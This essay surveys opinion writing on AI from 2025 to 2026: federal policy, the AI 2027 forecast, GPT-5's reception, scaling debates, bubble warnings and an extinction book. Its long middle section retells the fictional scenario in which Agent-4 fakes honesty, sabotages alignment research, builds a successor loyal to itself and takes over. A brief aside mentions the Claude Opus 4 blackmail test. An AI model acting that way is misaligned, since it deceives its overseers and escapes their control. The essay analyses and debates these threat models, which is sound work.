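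Federal agencies did adopt AI faster. The White House told them in April 2025 to remove obstacles to using it, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar. Federal policy also came closer to Cowen's advice about layoffs than to Klein's about reallocation. Around 300,000 people left the federal workforce that year, and in December the administration started recruiting about 1,000 technology specialists. The Food and Drug Administration, where Klein had expected the strain, cut about 3,500 jobs in April 2025. That month it also said it would phase out animal testing for some drugs, partly by using computer models, a change that could eventually ease the shortage of monkeys.

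In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center continued to test models with their developers' agreement. States made the binding rules, and California and New York required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans. Dispatches, a magazine hostile to Trump's policy, found that by March 2026 he had begun to accept some regulation on the issues that most bothered the public, and attributed this to discontent with technology oligarchs before the midterm elections.

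International talks, which the three writers had barely called for, took the longest to happen. The United States and China had discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence.

On jobs, Trump signed an order in April 2025 to promote AI education in schools, which was close to one of Roose's suggestions. The July plan also proposed a hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers. That would be a sensible first step if the change took ten years, but Klein expected it in two or three.

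## April to June 2025: the AI 2027 scenario on the opinion pages

In March 2025 columnists had written that AGI might be two or three years away, but they had said little about how it would arrive. On April 3 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story that described AGI's arrival almost month by month. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had accused OpenAI of recklessness after leaving it the year before. He wrote the story with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had answered Tyler Cowen in 2023, rewrote their draft to make it readable.

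### What happens in the scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents the leading American AI laboratories. In 2025 it and its rivals sell agents that bungle simple errands, while more specialized agents begin to do serious programming. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, because speeding up its own research will let it outpace its rivals. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets it improve its training methods 50 percent faster.

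China's government responds by merging the country's laboratories around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027 its spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2. The US president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. After that, US officials think any delay would help China.

In March 2027 OpenBrain automates coding. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only about four times faster, because the company still needs chips and time to run experiments. Agent-3 then helps automate the rest of a researcher's job. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and together they make a year's progress every week.

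AI 2027 supposes that Agent-4 has the wrong goals. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. The company also tried to train it to be honest, but could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. Agent-4 therefore learned to seem honest, and it treats its rules the way a profit-seeking chief executive might treat regulations. When staff add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, which suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging that research.

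A whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings to The New York Times in October. The White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. AI 2027 has two endings, and each begins with a vote of six to four.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about America. In 2029 the two sides make peace by agreeing to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which secretly serves the old ones. In mid-2030 this system decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

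In the other ending the committee slows down. Researchers cut off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut the system down and build weaker models that reason in English, so that people can follow what the models are planning. Meanwhile the president gets the trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which eventually regains the lead it lost during the delay. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, and a committee of ten to 20 executives and officials controls it.

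Even this ending needs a lot of luck. The warning signs have to appear, the committee has to believe them, and researchers have to solve in about three months a problem no one had solved before. AI 2027 called it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. It also stressed that neither ending was a recommendation.

### Where the dates came from

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had measured how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that models could finish. That time had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months since. Kokotajlo and his colleagues calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people years. They then allowed for the gap between METR's tests and real work.

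For each later milestone they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, and shortened that time by the help they expected from AI. This produced the following dates:

- March 2027: a superhuman coder, which can do the best programmer's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies.
- August 2027: a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same for every mental task in AI research.
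- November 2027: a superintelligent AI researcher, far better at the job than any person.
- December 2027: superintelligence.

The first date extends a measured trend, though the faster rate was only about a year old. The other three depend on judgments about systems that nobody had seen. AI 2027 described its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and said the changes of 2027 might happen about five times faster or slower. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which probably made the story more coherent but could not show that its dates were right.

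*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but not as a date by which it probably would. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and each of the next eight years 10 percent would consider 2027 the most likely year but still expect a longer wait. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he thought the chance was even, was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland later explained, on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

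The year in the title "AI 2027" worked against these warnings. Kokotajlo also weakened them when he told Kevin Roose that he and his colleagues predicted AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

### What the opinion writers kept

Roose visited the group's office before publication, and his column came out alongside the scenario. In the syndicated version, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he opened with Chinese spies and deceptive models and explained the four milestones. But he wrote that the story ends in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue. He left out the vote and both endings, so readers did not learn that disaster in the story depended on a choice. Instead, he asked Kokotajlo about 2030, and Kokotajlo said that perhaps "the people would be dead" if things went badly.

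Roose quoted Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, as saying the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. That criticism was too harsh on the coding forecast but fair for some later steps. Roose wasn't convinced that a superhuman AI programmer would automatically pick up the other skills it needed. He also distrusted forecasts in which progress meets no serious obstacle.

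Ross Douthat covered more of the scenario than any other columnist. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) and Kokotajlo discussed the job losses, the arms race, the AIs' hidden goals and both endings, but not the theft of Agent-2. The Times gave the episode the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A few minutes into the interview, Kokotajlo said his guess was now more like 2028, and Douthat welcomed the extra year.

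Douthat mainly doubted the scenario's speed. He had learned from years of writing about subjects such as zoning that a factory needs land and supply chains, which people control. He would bet on five to ten years between the design of a good robot plumber and many factories making them. Kokotajlo replied that a president who feared China would cut the red tape. He also argued that the delay would matter less than Douthat hoped. If the AIs had been deceiving the government, five years would be better than one, but someone would still have to discover the deception and act on it.

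This answer is good on extinction but weak on everything else. Workers are much better off with ten years to adjust than with one, and a slower build-up would also give more people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

Douthat raised two more problems that columnists had mostly ignored. He thought even the good ending was hard to reconcile with democracy, because whoever gave the superintelligences their orders would hold nearly all the power. Kokotajlo agreed that this would happen by default, but thought Congress could oversee AI systems as it oversees the army. Douthat also doubted that governments ever regulate against harms people haven't yet experienced, and wondered whether it would take a deadly accident. Kokotajlo feared it would be too late by the time the main danger became apparent. He found it somewhat reassuring that chatbots already lied to their users, because companies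 could study the problem while it was small.

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, took up the scenario in his newsletter after Vice President Vance mentioned it to Douthat. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, the model in the blackmail test that Amodei described in June. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, Pethokoukis (2025) asked ChatGPT and Claude how far the world had moved along the scenario's timeline. ChatGPT placed the new model at September or October 2025 on that timeline and Claude placed itself a little later, though chatbots' answers to this question are poor evidence.

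Pethokoukis kept the scenario's October decision but not its date, writing that it might be two years away, or ten, or in the 22nd century. He described the scenario as more of a thought experiment than a forecast, although AI 2027 gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". He opposed a pause, and wanted faster permits for data centers and federal rules that would override state laws. But he also wanted public money for alignment research, exercises like the war games of the Cold War, and immediate talks with China.

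Pethokoukis based his case for talks on an argument by the strategist James Schlesinger, who criticized American analysts for assuming that Soviet planners thought as they did. The Americans, who remembered Pearl Harbor, expected a huge Soviet force of long-range bombers and missiles. The Soviets remembered the German invasion of 1941 and prioritized weapons for a war in Europe. Pethokoukis concluded that leaders should find out what their Chinese counterparts believe about AGI instead of guessing.

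The analogy fits the rivalry in the scenario but leaves out the AIs, which, unlike Soviet missiles, have aims of their own. In the race ending, Washington and Beijing reach an agreement, but the AIs write it. That is a better reason for early talks than any Pethokoukis gave, because officials would need to negotiate before they came to depend on AI for advice. The scenario also counts against his wish for companies to keep pushing forward until the danger is clearer, because Agent-4 is already running the research by the time the committee votes.

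In *You're not ready for the AI revolution*, a guest essay in the Minnesota Star Tribune, the St. Paul writer Moses Bratrud (2025) wrote that prominent researchers were confident of creating superintelligence by 2027. The essay shared little else with AI 2027 and didn't name it, so he may have taken the year from another source, and "confident" overstated the certainty of the scenario's forecast. He believed as a Christian that no machine could be truly intelligent, but thought an imitation could still take over. He demanded audits, a built-in shutdown mechanism like a nuclear reactor's, and a ban on models that can form their own goals until developers prove they can contain them. The ban went further than anything Roose, Douthat or Pethokoukis proposed. The shutdown mechanism would not have saved anyone in the scenario's race ending, because for months people could have turned the system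 off but saw no reason to.

### The rival thesis

Joshua Rothman had sketched a fast future and a slow one for AI in his spring essay. In "Two Paths for A.I.", which The New Yorker published on May 27, he compared expert accounts of both. *AI 2027* described the fast future, and "AI as Normal Technology", an April essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, described the slow one.

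"AI as Normal Technology" called AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and predicted that it would transform the economy over decades. It distinguished inventing a method from making useful products, and both from the slow process of adoption, in which organizations change how they work. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around them. Hospitals and banks would be even slower to let AI make decisions that could kill or ruin people.

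This argument, which resembles Douthat's, is strong against the second half of the scenario, where robots fill the world in a couple of years. It is much weaker against the first half, because until late 2027 the scenario requires only one adopter, an AI company using its own product to do its own research, and no company is better placed to adopt the product quickly.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments does bear on the first half. They denied that intelligence by itself brings power. People have long used tools to control things stronger than themselves, they argued, and could limit what an AI can access, monitor it with other software and install automatic cutoffs. They also doubted that any AI would greatly outdo trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Agent-5 takes over largely by persuasion, so if they are right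 about its limits, the race ending is implausible.

The two camps therefore differ most over whether a system could soon become so capable that its owners could no longer control it. Members of both camps clarified this in a joint article in November 2025. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a system could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should be able to see what happens inside the companies.

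The two sides also disagree about what governments should do before anyone knows who is right. Kokotajlo's side would focus on the few leading companies. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and they preferred to make society more resilient. Both views appeared on the opinion pages over a long period, and Ezra Klein talked with Narayanan in 2026.

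Rothman ended by arguing that when machines do more of the work and fewer people remain in charge, each of those people is responsible for more. This argument fits well with the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee members are still responsible in this sense, but they act on evidence the AI has faked.

### Longer, then shorter

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later through 2025, as opinion columns grew more doubtful. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 by the following January. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Both cited better models of progress, and Kokotajlo wrote in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

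In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading AI expert, had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing their old most likely year with their new median. They were right, since his median had actually moved by about two and a half years. But they admitted that they had put the most likely year in the title and had not reported their medians prominently.

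In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. The best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at an annual rate of about $20 billion. The largest shortfall was in how much AI sped up AI research, which the rest of the scenario depends on. According to Second Thoughts, that speedup was only 17 percent of the prediction.

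The forecasts began to shorten in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

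The sharp change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November.

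The update now unanimously forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. It put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent, and called for an industry-wide pause.

The new forecast relied heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and three times. The forecasters also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but one of these depended on staff reports of their own productivity. The forecasters' own model had been wrong in November, and they couldn't yet explain why. Still, several rough methods gave about the same year, and the research speedup, which had been the scenario's least accurate prediction in February, was now ahead of schedule.

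By November 2026, much of what the scenario predicted for its first two years had happened. Unreliable personal agents had appeared, followed soon after by useful coding agents. The leading companies' revenue had exceeded the prediction, and AI was speeding up AI research. But China had not merged its laboratories into one project, as it does in the scenario, and the US government had agreed to talk with China about superintelligence, which it refuses to do in the scenario. The theft of Agent-2 was not predicted until February 2027, and the superhuman coder not until March.

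## August to December 2025: doubts after GPT-5 and warnings of a bubble

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, four months after *AI 2027* came out. By the end of the month, opinion pages that had run pieces in the spring on whether government was ready for AGI were running pieces on why AGI might not be close. In the autumn, columnists also began to doubt the investment in AI. The two doubts are separate, because a technology can improve quickly while its investors go broke, as many did with railroads and the early internet.

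### What OpenAI released

Sam Altman had raised expectations all year. In a January post, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum, 2025). Shortly before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars. Marcus pointed out in *GPT-5* that the rebels blow it up. At the launch, Altman compared GPT-3 with a high school student and GPT-5 with "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

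According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, GPT-5 consisted of two models and software that chose between them for each question. One model answered quickly and was an improved version of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. The other worked step by step like o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in April. GPT-5 had leading scores on a standard test of fixing software bugs and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and it made up facts much less often than earlier OpenAI models. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), Puck's report on the day of the release, put Elon Musk's Grok 4 well ahead of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find much easier than machines do.

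Some of the disappointment had little to do with GPT-5's ability. Altman said the switch had broken on the first day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and thousands of people signed a petition that got GPT-4o back for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* opens with a funeral that about 200 people had just held in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models Anthropic had retired. The petition is better evidence that people grow fond of chatbots than that progress has slowed, though Marcus counted it against GPT-5.

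The name did more lasting damage, because people expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and much of that jump had already happened in smaller steps. Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, explained that OpenAI needed to release something called GPT-5 but had nothing that could meet expectations, so it used the name for a reboot of ChatGPT as a product. METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of finishing coding tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3 and about five minutes for GPT-4. The gain since o3 fits METR's long-run doubling time of seven months but is slower than the four-month doubling time *AI 2027* had relied on.

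Few ordinary users had seen the steps in between. Altman said that before GPT-5, fewer than 1 percent of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. So the people most likely to be impressed by GPT-5 were mostly not its reviewers.

Zvi, in *GPT-5*, agreed that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped the model, but thought at least two of its versions were the best in their class. He called the reaction a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" because the forces that had made people overrate R1 in January were now working against OpenAI. The comparison is good because in both cases people read a trend into a single release. Gamblers did the same, and Marcus reported that the odds on the prediction market Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75 percent to 14 percent within an hour.

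### Newport and Marcus on scaling

Cal Newport's article "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" appeared in The New Yorker on August 12. In a summary on his website, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he divided chatbot development into two stages: pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and post-training, in which its makers refine it for particular kinds of task. He compared the first to building a car and the second to souping it up. He attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to bigger models and more text. He wrote that this approach brought smaller gains after GPT-4, and that from the fall of 2024 the companies turned to post-training, which raised scores on particular tests without bringing similarly broad improvements.

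Newport's history is largely right, but his car metaphor assumes that post-training can only tune what is already there, which is the point in dispute. DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason in post-training, which let it solve problems that the original model could not. Nobody knew in August how far that method would go. Understanding AI suspected that it too was reaching diminishing returns, because six months had passed without a big jump, but conceded that this was hard to know. Newport's evidence that customers had noticed no improvement was also thin, consisting of a remark by Marcus that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were a lot more useful than those of 2024.

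In a Times guest essay on September 3, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) argued that scaling, the idea that more data and computing would lead to AGI, was a guess based on past trends that the industry had treated as a law of nature. He wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and that Meta's very large Llama 4 had mostly failed. He thought the chance of AGI by 2027 now looked remote, and that Congress should legislate on the burdens the companies were placing on the public, from deepfakes to energy use.

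The Grok comparison proves less than Marcus wanted. Altman had written in February that each equal gain in ability takes many times more resources than the last, so a moderate gain from 100 times the training is roughly what we should expect if the scaling idea is right. Such a gain is a reason to doubt that scaling is worth the money, a point the philosopher Toby Ord had made in January under the name "scaling paradox".

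Marcus went further than Newport and explained what he thought language models lacked. People, he argued, keep a running model of the world in their heads, as a reader of a novel remembers who the characters are and what they want. Language models have no such model, and he thought this was why they make illegal chess moves however many games they train on. He also argued that people are born with basic notions of time, space and causality, and can reason slowly as well as react quickly. He wanted "neurosymbolic" systems, which join neural networks to explicit rules of the kind used in logic and programming.

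In his August post, Marcus had relied on a study from Arizona State University, which called step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" on problems unlike those in a model's training data. He wrote that this was true "even in the latest, greatest models". But the Arizona team had trained very small models from scratch on artificial puzzles, which is a good way to isolate a cause but provides poor evidence about GPT-5.

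### The AI that already existed

In an August 19 guest essay for the Times, "Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.," Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, who researches AI policy in his office, argued that AI companies' fixation on AGI alienated the public and distracted the companies from uses for the models they already had. New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) reproduced long passages of the essay. Chinese companies, meanwhile, were putting AI into hospitals, electric cars and the superapp WeChat, and Chinese villages held contests to improve AI tools for the harvest. Schmidt and Xu credited these uses with making the Chinese public more hopeful about AI. They thought that refining existing models could already deliver many of the benefits people expected from AGI in science, education and health care.

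In April, Schmidt had said that AGI would arrive within three to five years (Fortune China, 2025). He could still expect AGI and think it unwise to chase it, so he hadn't strictly contradicted himself, but his emphasis had changed a lot. The advice to use existing AI was sound whatever happened next. But the choice he and Xu offered was partly false, because the cheap tools that companies put into cars and hospitals are usually derived from frontier models.

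David Wallace-Wells wrote about the change of mood in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (Wallace-Wells, 2025). He began with the survey of researchers' fears that had frightened readers in 2023, and observed that "the vibes are pretty different" now. The big text of 2024 had been Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and that of 2025 might be "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Aschenbrenner was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund that had returned 47 percent in six months. Tyler Cowen now stressed how hard it was to fit AI into human institutions, and Altman had told CNBC that AGI was not "a superuseful term".

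Wallace-Wells saw the same pattern in nuclear proliferation, climate change and pandemics, where prophecy gives way to routine. Those dangers did not shrink when people got used to them, so the comparison offers little comfort. He seemed to know this, writing that a third of Americans reportedly used AI every day, that students and teachers increasingly depended on it, and that the promised future was "both farther off and already here". He concluded that the past year might reassure readers that no Skynet was imminent, but should not make them confident about what was coming.

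In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had moved somewhat closer to their view because of GPT-5 that they might not understand it. The view was based on slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected even if the models kept improving.

### Klein's thumbprint

Ezra Klein disagreed with the reviewers in an August 24 column, which the Oman Observer reprinted in shortened form as *How GPT-5 surprised me* (2025). He accepted that GPT-5 had only slightly extended the limits of what AI could do, and said it was less of a shock because OpenAI had released so much since GPT-4. But he was "filled with wonder and nerves". He compared using GPT-5 to setting up a fingerprint lock on a phone, where each touch fills in more of the image until the print is complete.

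As in March, part of his evidence was how a tool felt to him. He had better evidence that people were adopting AI without waiting for their institutions. About eight in ten programmers in one survey used it, and many lawyers used it on their own rather than through their firms' official tools. He also cited an American Medical Association finding that two in three doctors were "consulting" AI, a word that makes their use sound more clinical than it was, since the association counted paperwork such as billing codes and visit notes.

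Klein said less about timing than he had in the spring, and he no longer gave the deadline that had made his March episode so urgent. He still expected AI to improve, "though how far and how fast I don't pretend to know", but he doubted stories such as *AI 2027*, in which a machine takes power without first making an obvious mistake. He worried more that people would come to love and depend on chatbots, and about electricity, since data centers would use more energy than Japan by 2030. He also suggested that if the companies became as profitable as they hoped, ordinary taxes would not cover what they owed everyone whose writing had trained the models.

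### How the doubts about progress fared

AI progress had not slowed in 2025, at least by the measures that forecasters had chosen in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the results with forecasts for the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. On a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

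The following year went much worse for the doubters. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18.

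Todd himself had guessed that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a bolder guess than most. It reached 94 percent by September. Most members of a forecasting panel he belonged to expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at coding tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

Todd had long argued that AGI might come soon, so his conclusion supports his existing view, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he had made several of them formally, before anyone knew the results, and he included the one that might prove too high, a guess that the leading companies' annualized revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

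Newport's claim that pretraining had stalled, and that the methods replacing it could only refine existing models, looks wrong. Todd counted four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. All four were still working in late 2026. The coding agents that ended the gloomy mood early that year depended heavily on the last three, which shows how much Newport had underestimated them.

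Marcus was right that size alone would not be enough. The companies had to add other methods, and some of those, such as having a model run code, owe something to the rule-based tradition he defended. But he was wrong about what would follow. In July, when Schmidt predicted the kind of mathematical progress that came in 2026, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In August he asked how AI could "invent new science" when it could not summarize existing papers accurately. By October 2026, Todd wrote, AI had solved hundreds of open problems and seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a handful of famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for a feat of that kind was about 2054.

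His other prediction, that AGI by 2027 was unlikely, is still open. So is Newport's belief that the companies cannot build superintelligence, though the year's events gave little support to either view. Newport repeated his belief in September 2026 in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

The doubters' most accurate predictions were about the economy. Newport had predicted in The New Yorker that AI would change programming dramatically without massively disrupting the job market, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to take decades. Todd found no large effects on growth or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected, though this is a short test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

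### The bubble columns

Wallace-Wells had already listed signs of a boom in August. By some accounts, AI companies were responsible for as much as 60 percent of the stock market's recent growth. Spending on AI had passed that of the 1990s telecom frenzy and, by some estimates, was approaching that of the railroads. Altman agreed that it was a bubble that would cost some people huge sums and leave useful things behind.

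Derek Thompson, Klein's coauthor on *Abundance*, published "This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop" in his newsletter on October 2. He wrote that technology companies would spend about $400 billion that year on AI infrastructure, while American consumers spent about $12 billion a year on AI services. He thought AI could be both the most important technology of the century and a bubble. His comparison overstates the gap because businesses and foreigners also pay for AI, but customers' total spending in 2025 was still far below $400 billion.

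A few days later Ruchir Sharma, an investor who writes a column for the Financial Times, called America "one big bet on AI". He attributed 40 percent of the year's economic growth to AI investment and 80 percent of the gains in American stocks to AI companies. The first figure is probably too high, because many of the chips and servers are imported, and imports don't add to American output. Gita Gopinath, a former second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in a guest essay for The Economist that a crash on the scale of the dot-com one would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. Her estimate covered the damage from such a crash, not its likelihood.

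AI companies made unusual deals with one another during the boom. In September Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would build data centers and fill them with Nvidia's chips, so part of the investment would return to Nvidia as sales. In October Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to supply chips to OpenAI, and gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it took delivery. Matt Levine, the Bloomberg columnist, imagined OpenAI offering to pay for the chips with the rise in AMD's share price that news of the order would cause. AMD's shares rose about 24 percent on the day the companies announced the deal.

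Telecom equipment makers lent their customers money to buy equipment in the 1990s, and lost both the loans and the customers when the boom ended. Nvidia would own part of OpenAI in return for its money, which is safer than a bad loan only if OpenAI does well. The announced sums were also larger than the firm commitments, and Nvidia warned investors in November that it might never sign a final agreement.

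That month Altman said OpenAI's own commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the company's annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the time.

Critics also doubted that customers were getting much for their money. A report from a group at MIT found that 95 percent of organizations had seen no measurable return on generative AI. But the report was based on a few dozen interviews, a small survey and a review of public projects, and companies' first attempts with new tools often fail. In The New Yorker, Newport had quoted Ed Zitron's estimate that the industry was a $50 billion market, not a trillion-dollar one.

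Later figures undercut that estimate. Todd reported that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $100 billion. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September, when *AI 2027* had projected $38 billion for the largest company.

This answers the writers who thought nobody would pay. Thompson and Sharma had worried about how much the companies were betting, and revenue alone cannot resolve that worry, because the companies must also pay for chips, power and the next model. Even the two companies' combined revenue in July 2026 was below the average amount OpenAI alone had promised to spend each year. Fast progress can also make it harder to turn a profit, since a rival's better model can wipe out the value of an expensive one in months.

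### The book about extinction

People who feared that AI could cause human extinction were louder in the same months. In August, *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), in The Atlantic, suggested that they might soon see a resurgence, partly because a long, data-filled report such as *AI 2027* is harder to dismiss than an open letter. One of them, Nate Soares, president of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the magazine that he now put more effort into raising awareness than into research.

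His book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on September 16 and expands the argument Yudkowsky made in TIME in 2023. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, rather than writing it line by line. The book argues that, as a result, nobody chooses what the system ends up wanting. It compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children but did not stop them from inventing contraception. A machine far smarter than its makers, with aims that only roughly matched its training, would pursue those aims, the book argues, and people would die as a side effect. It calls for treaties to stop such work, backed by force if necessary. Yudkowsky told Semafor, "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

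Tyler Cowen had attacked the book two months before it went on sale. After Musk's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, some people took this as proof that AI was hard to control. In a Free Press column excerpted in *How to talk to the AIs* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Cowen replied that the doomsday prophets were the ones "out of control and not aligned with the interests of humanity". He was using their own vocabulary against them, which is not a reason to think AI is safe.

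Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky for the Times in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). He wrote that when they first met, Yudkowsky told Roose there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) answered the book's list of ignored dangers with failed prophecies, and recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer also conceded that a serial doom-monger can be right. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to distrust the 99.5 percent figure, but it doesn't refute the argument about training. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated whether the book was correct as the only question that mattered.

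Maureen Dowd's *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look* (2025) opened with Ani, a flirtatious cartoon "companion" in Grok. Dowd feared that lonely young men would prefer Ani to human women. She then turned to Yudkowsky's book, and he told her that current models were "small, cute hatchling dragons" that would soon breathe fire and be smarter than people. She concluded, "An Armageddon is coming." The Star in Malaysia printed the column under the headline *We're all going to die soonish*.

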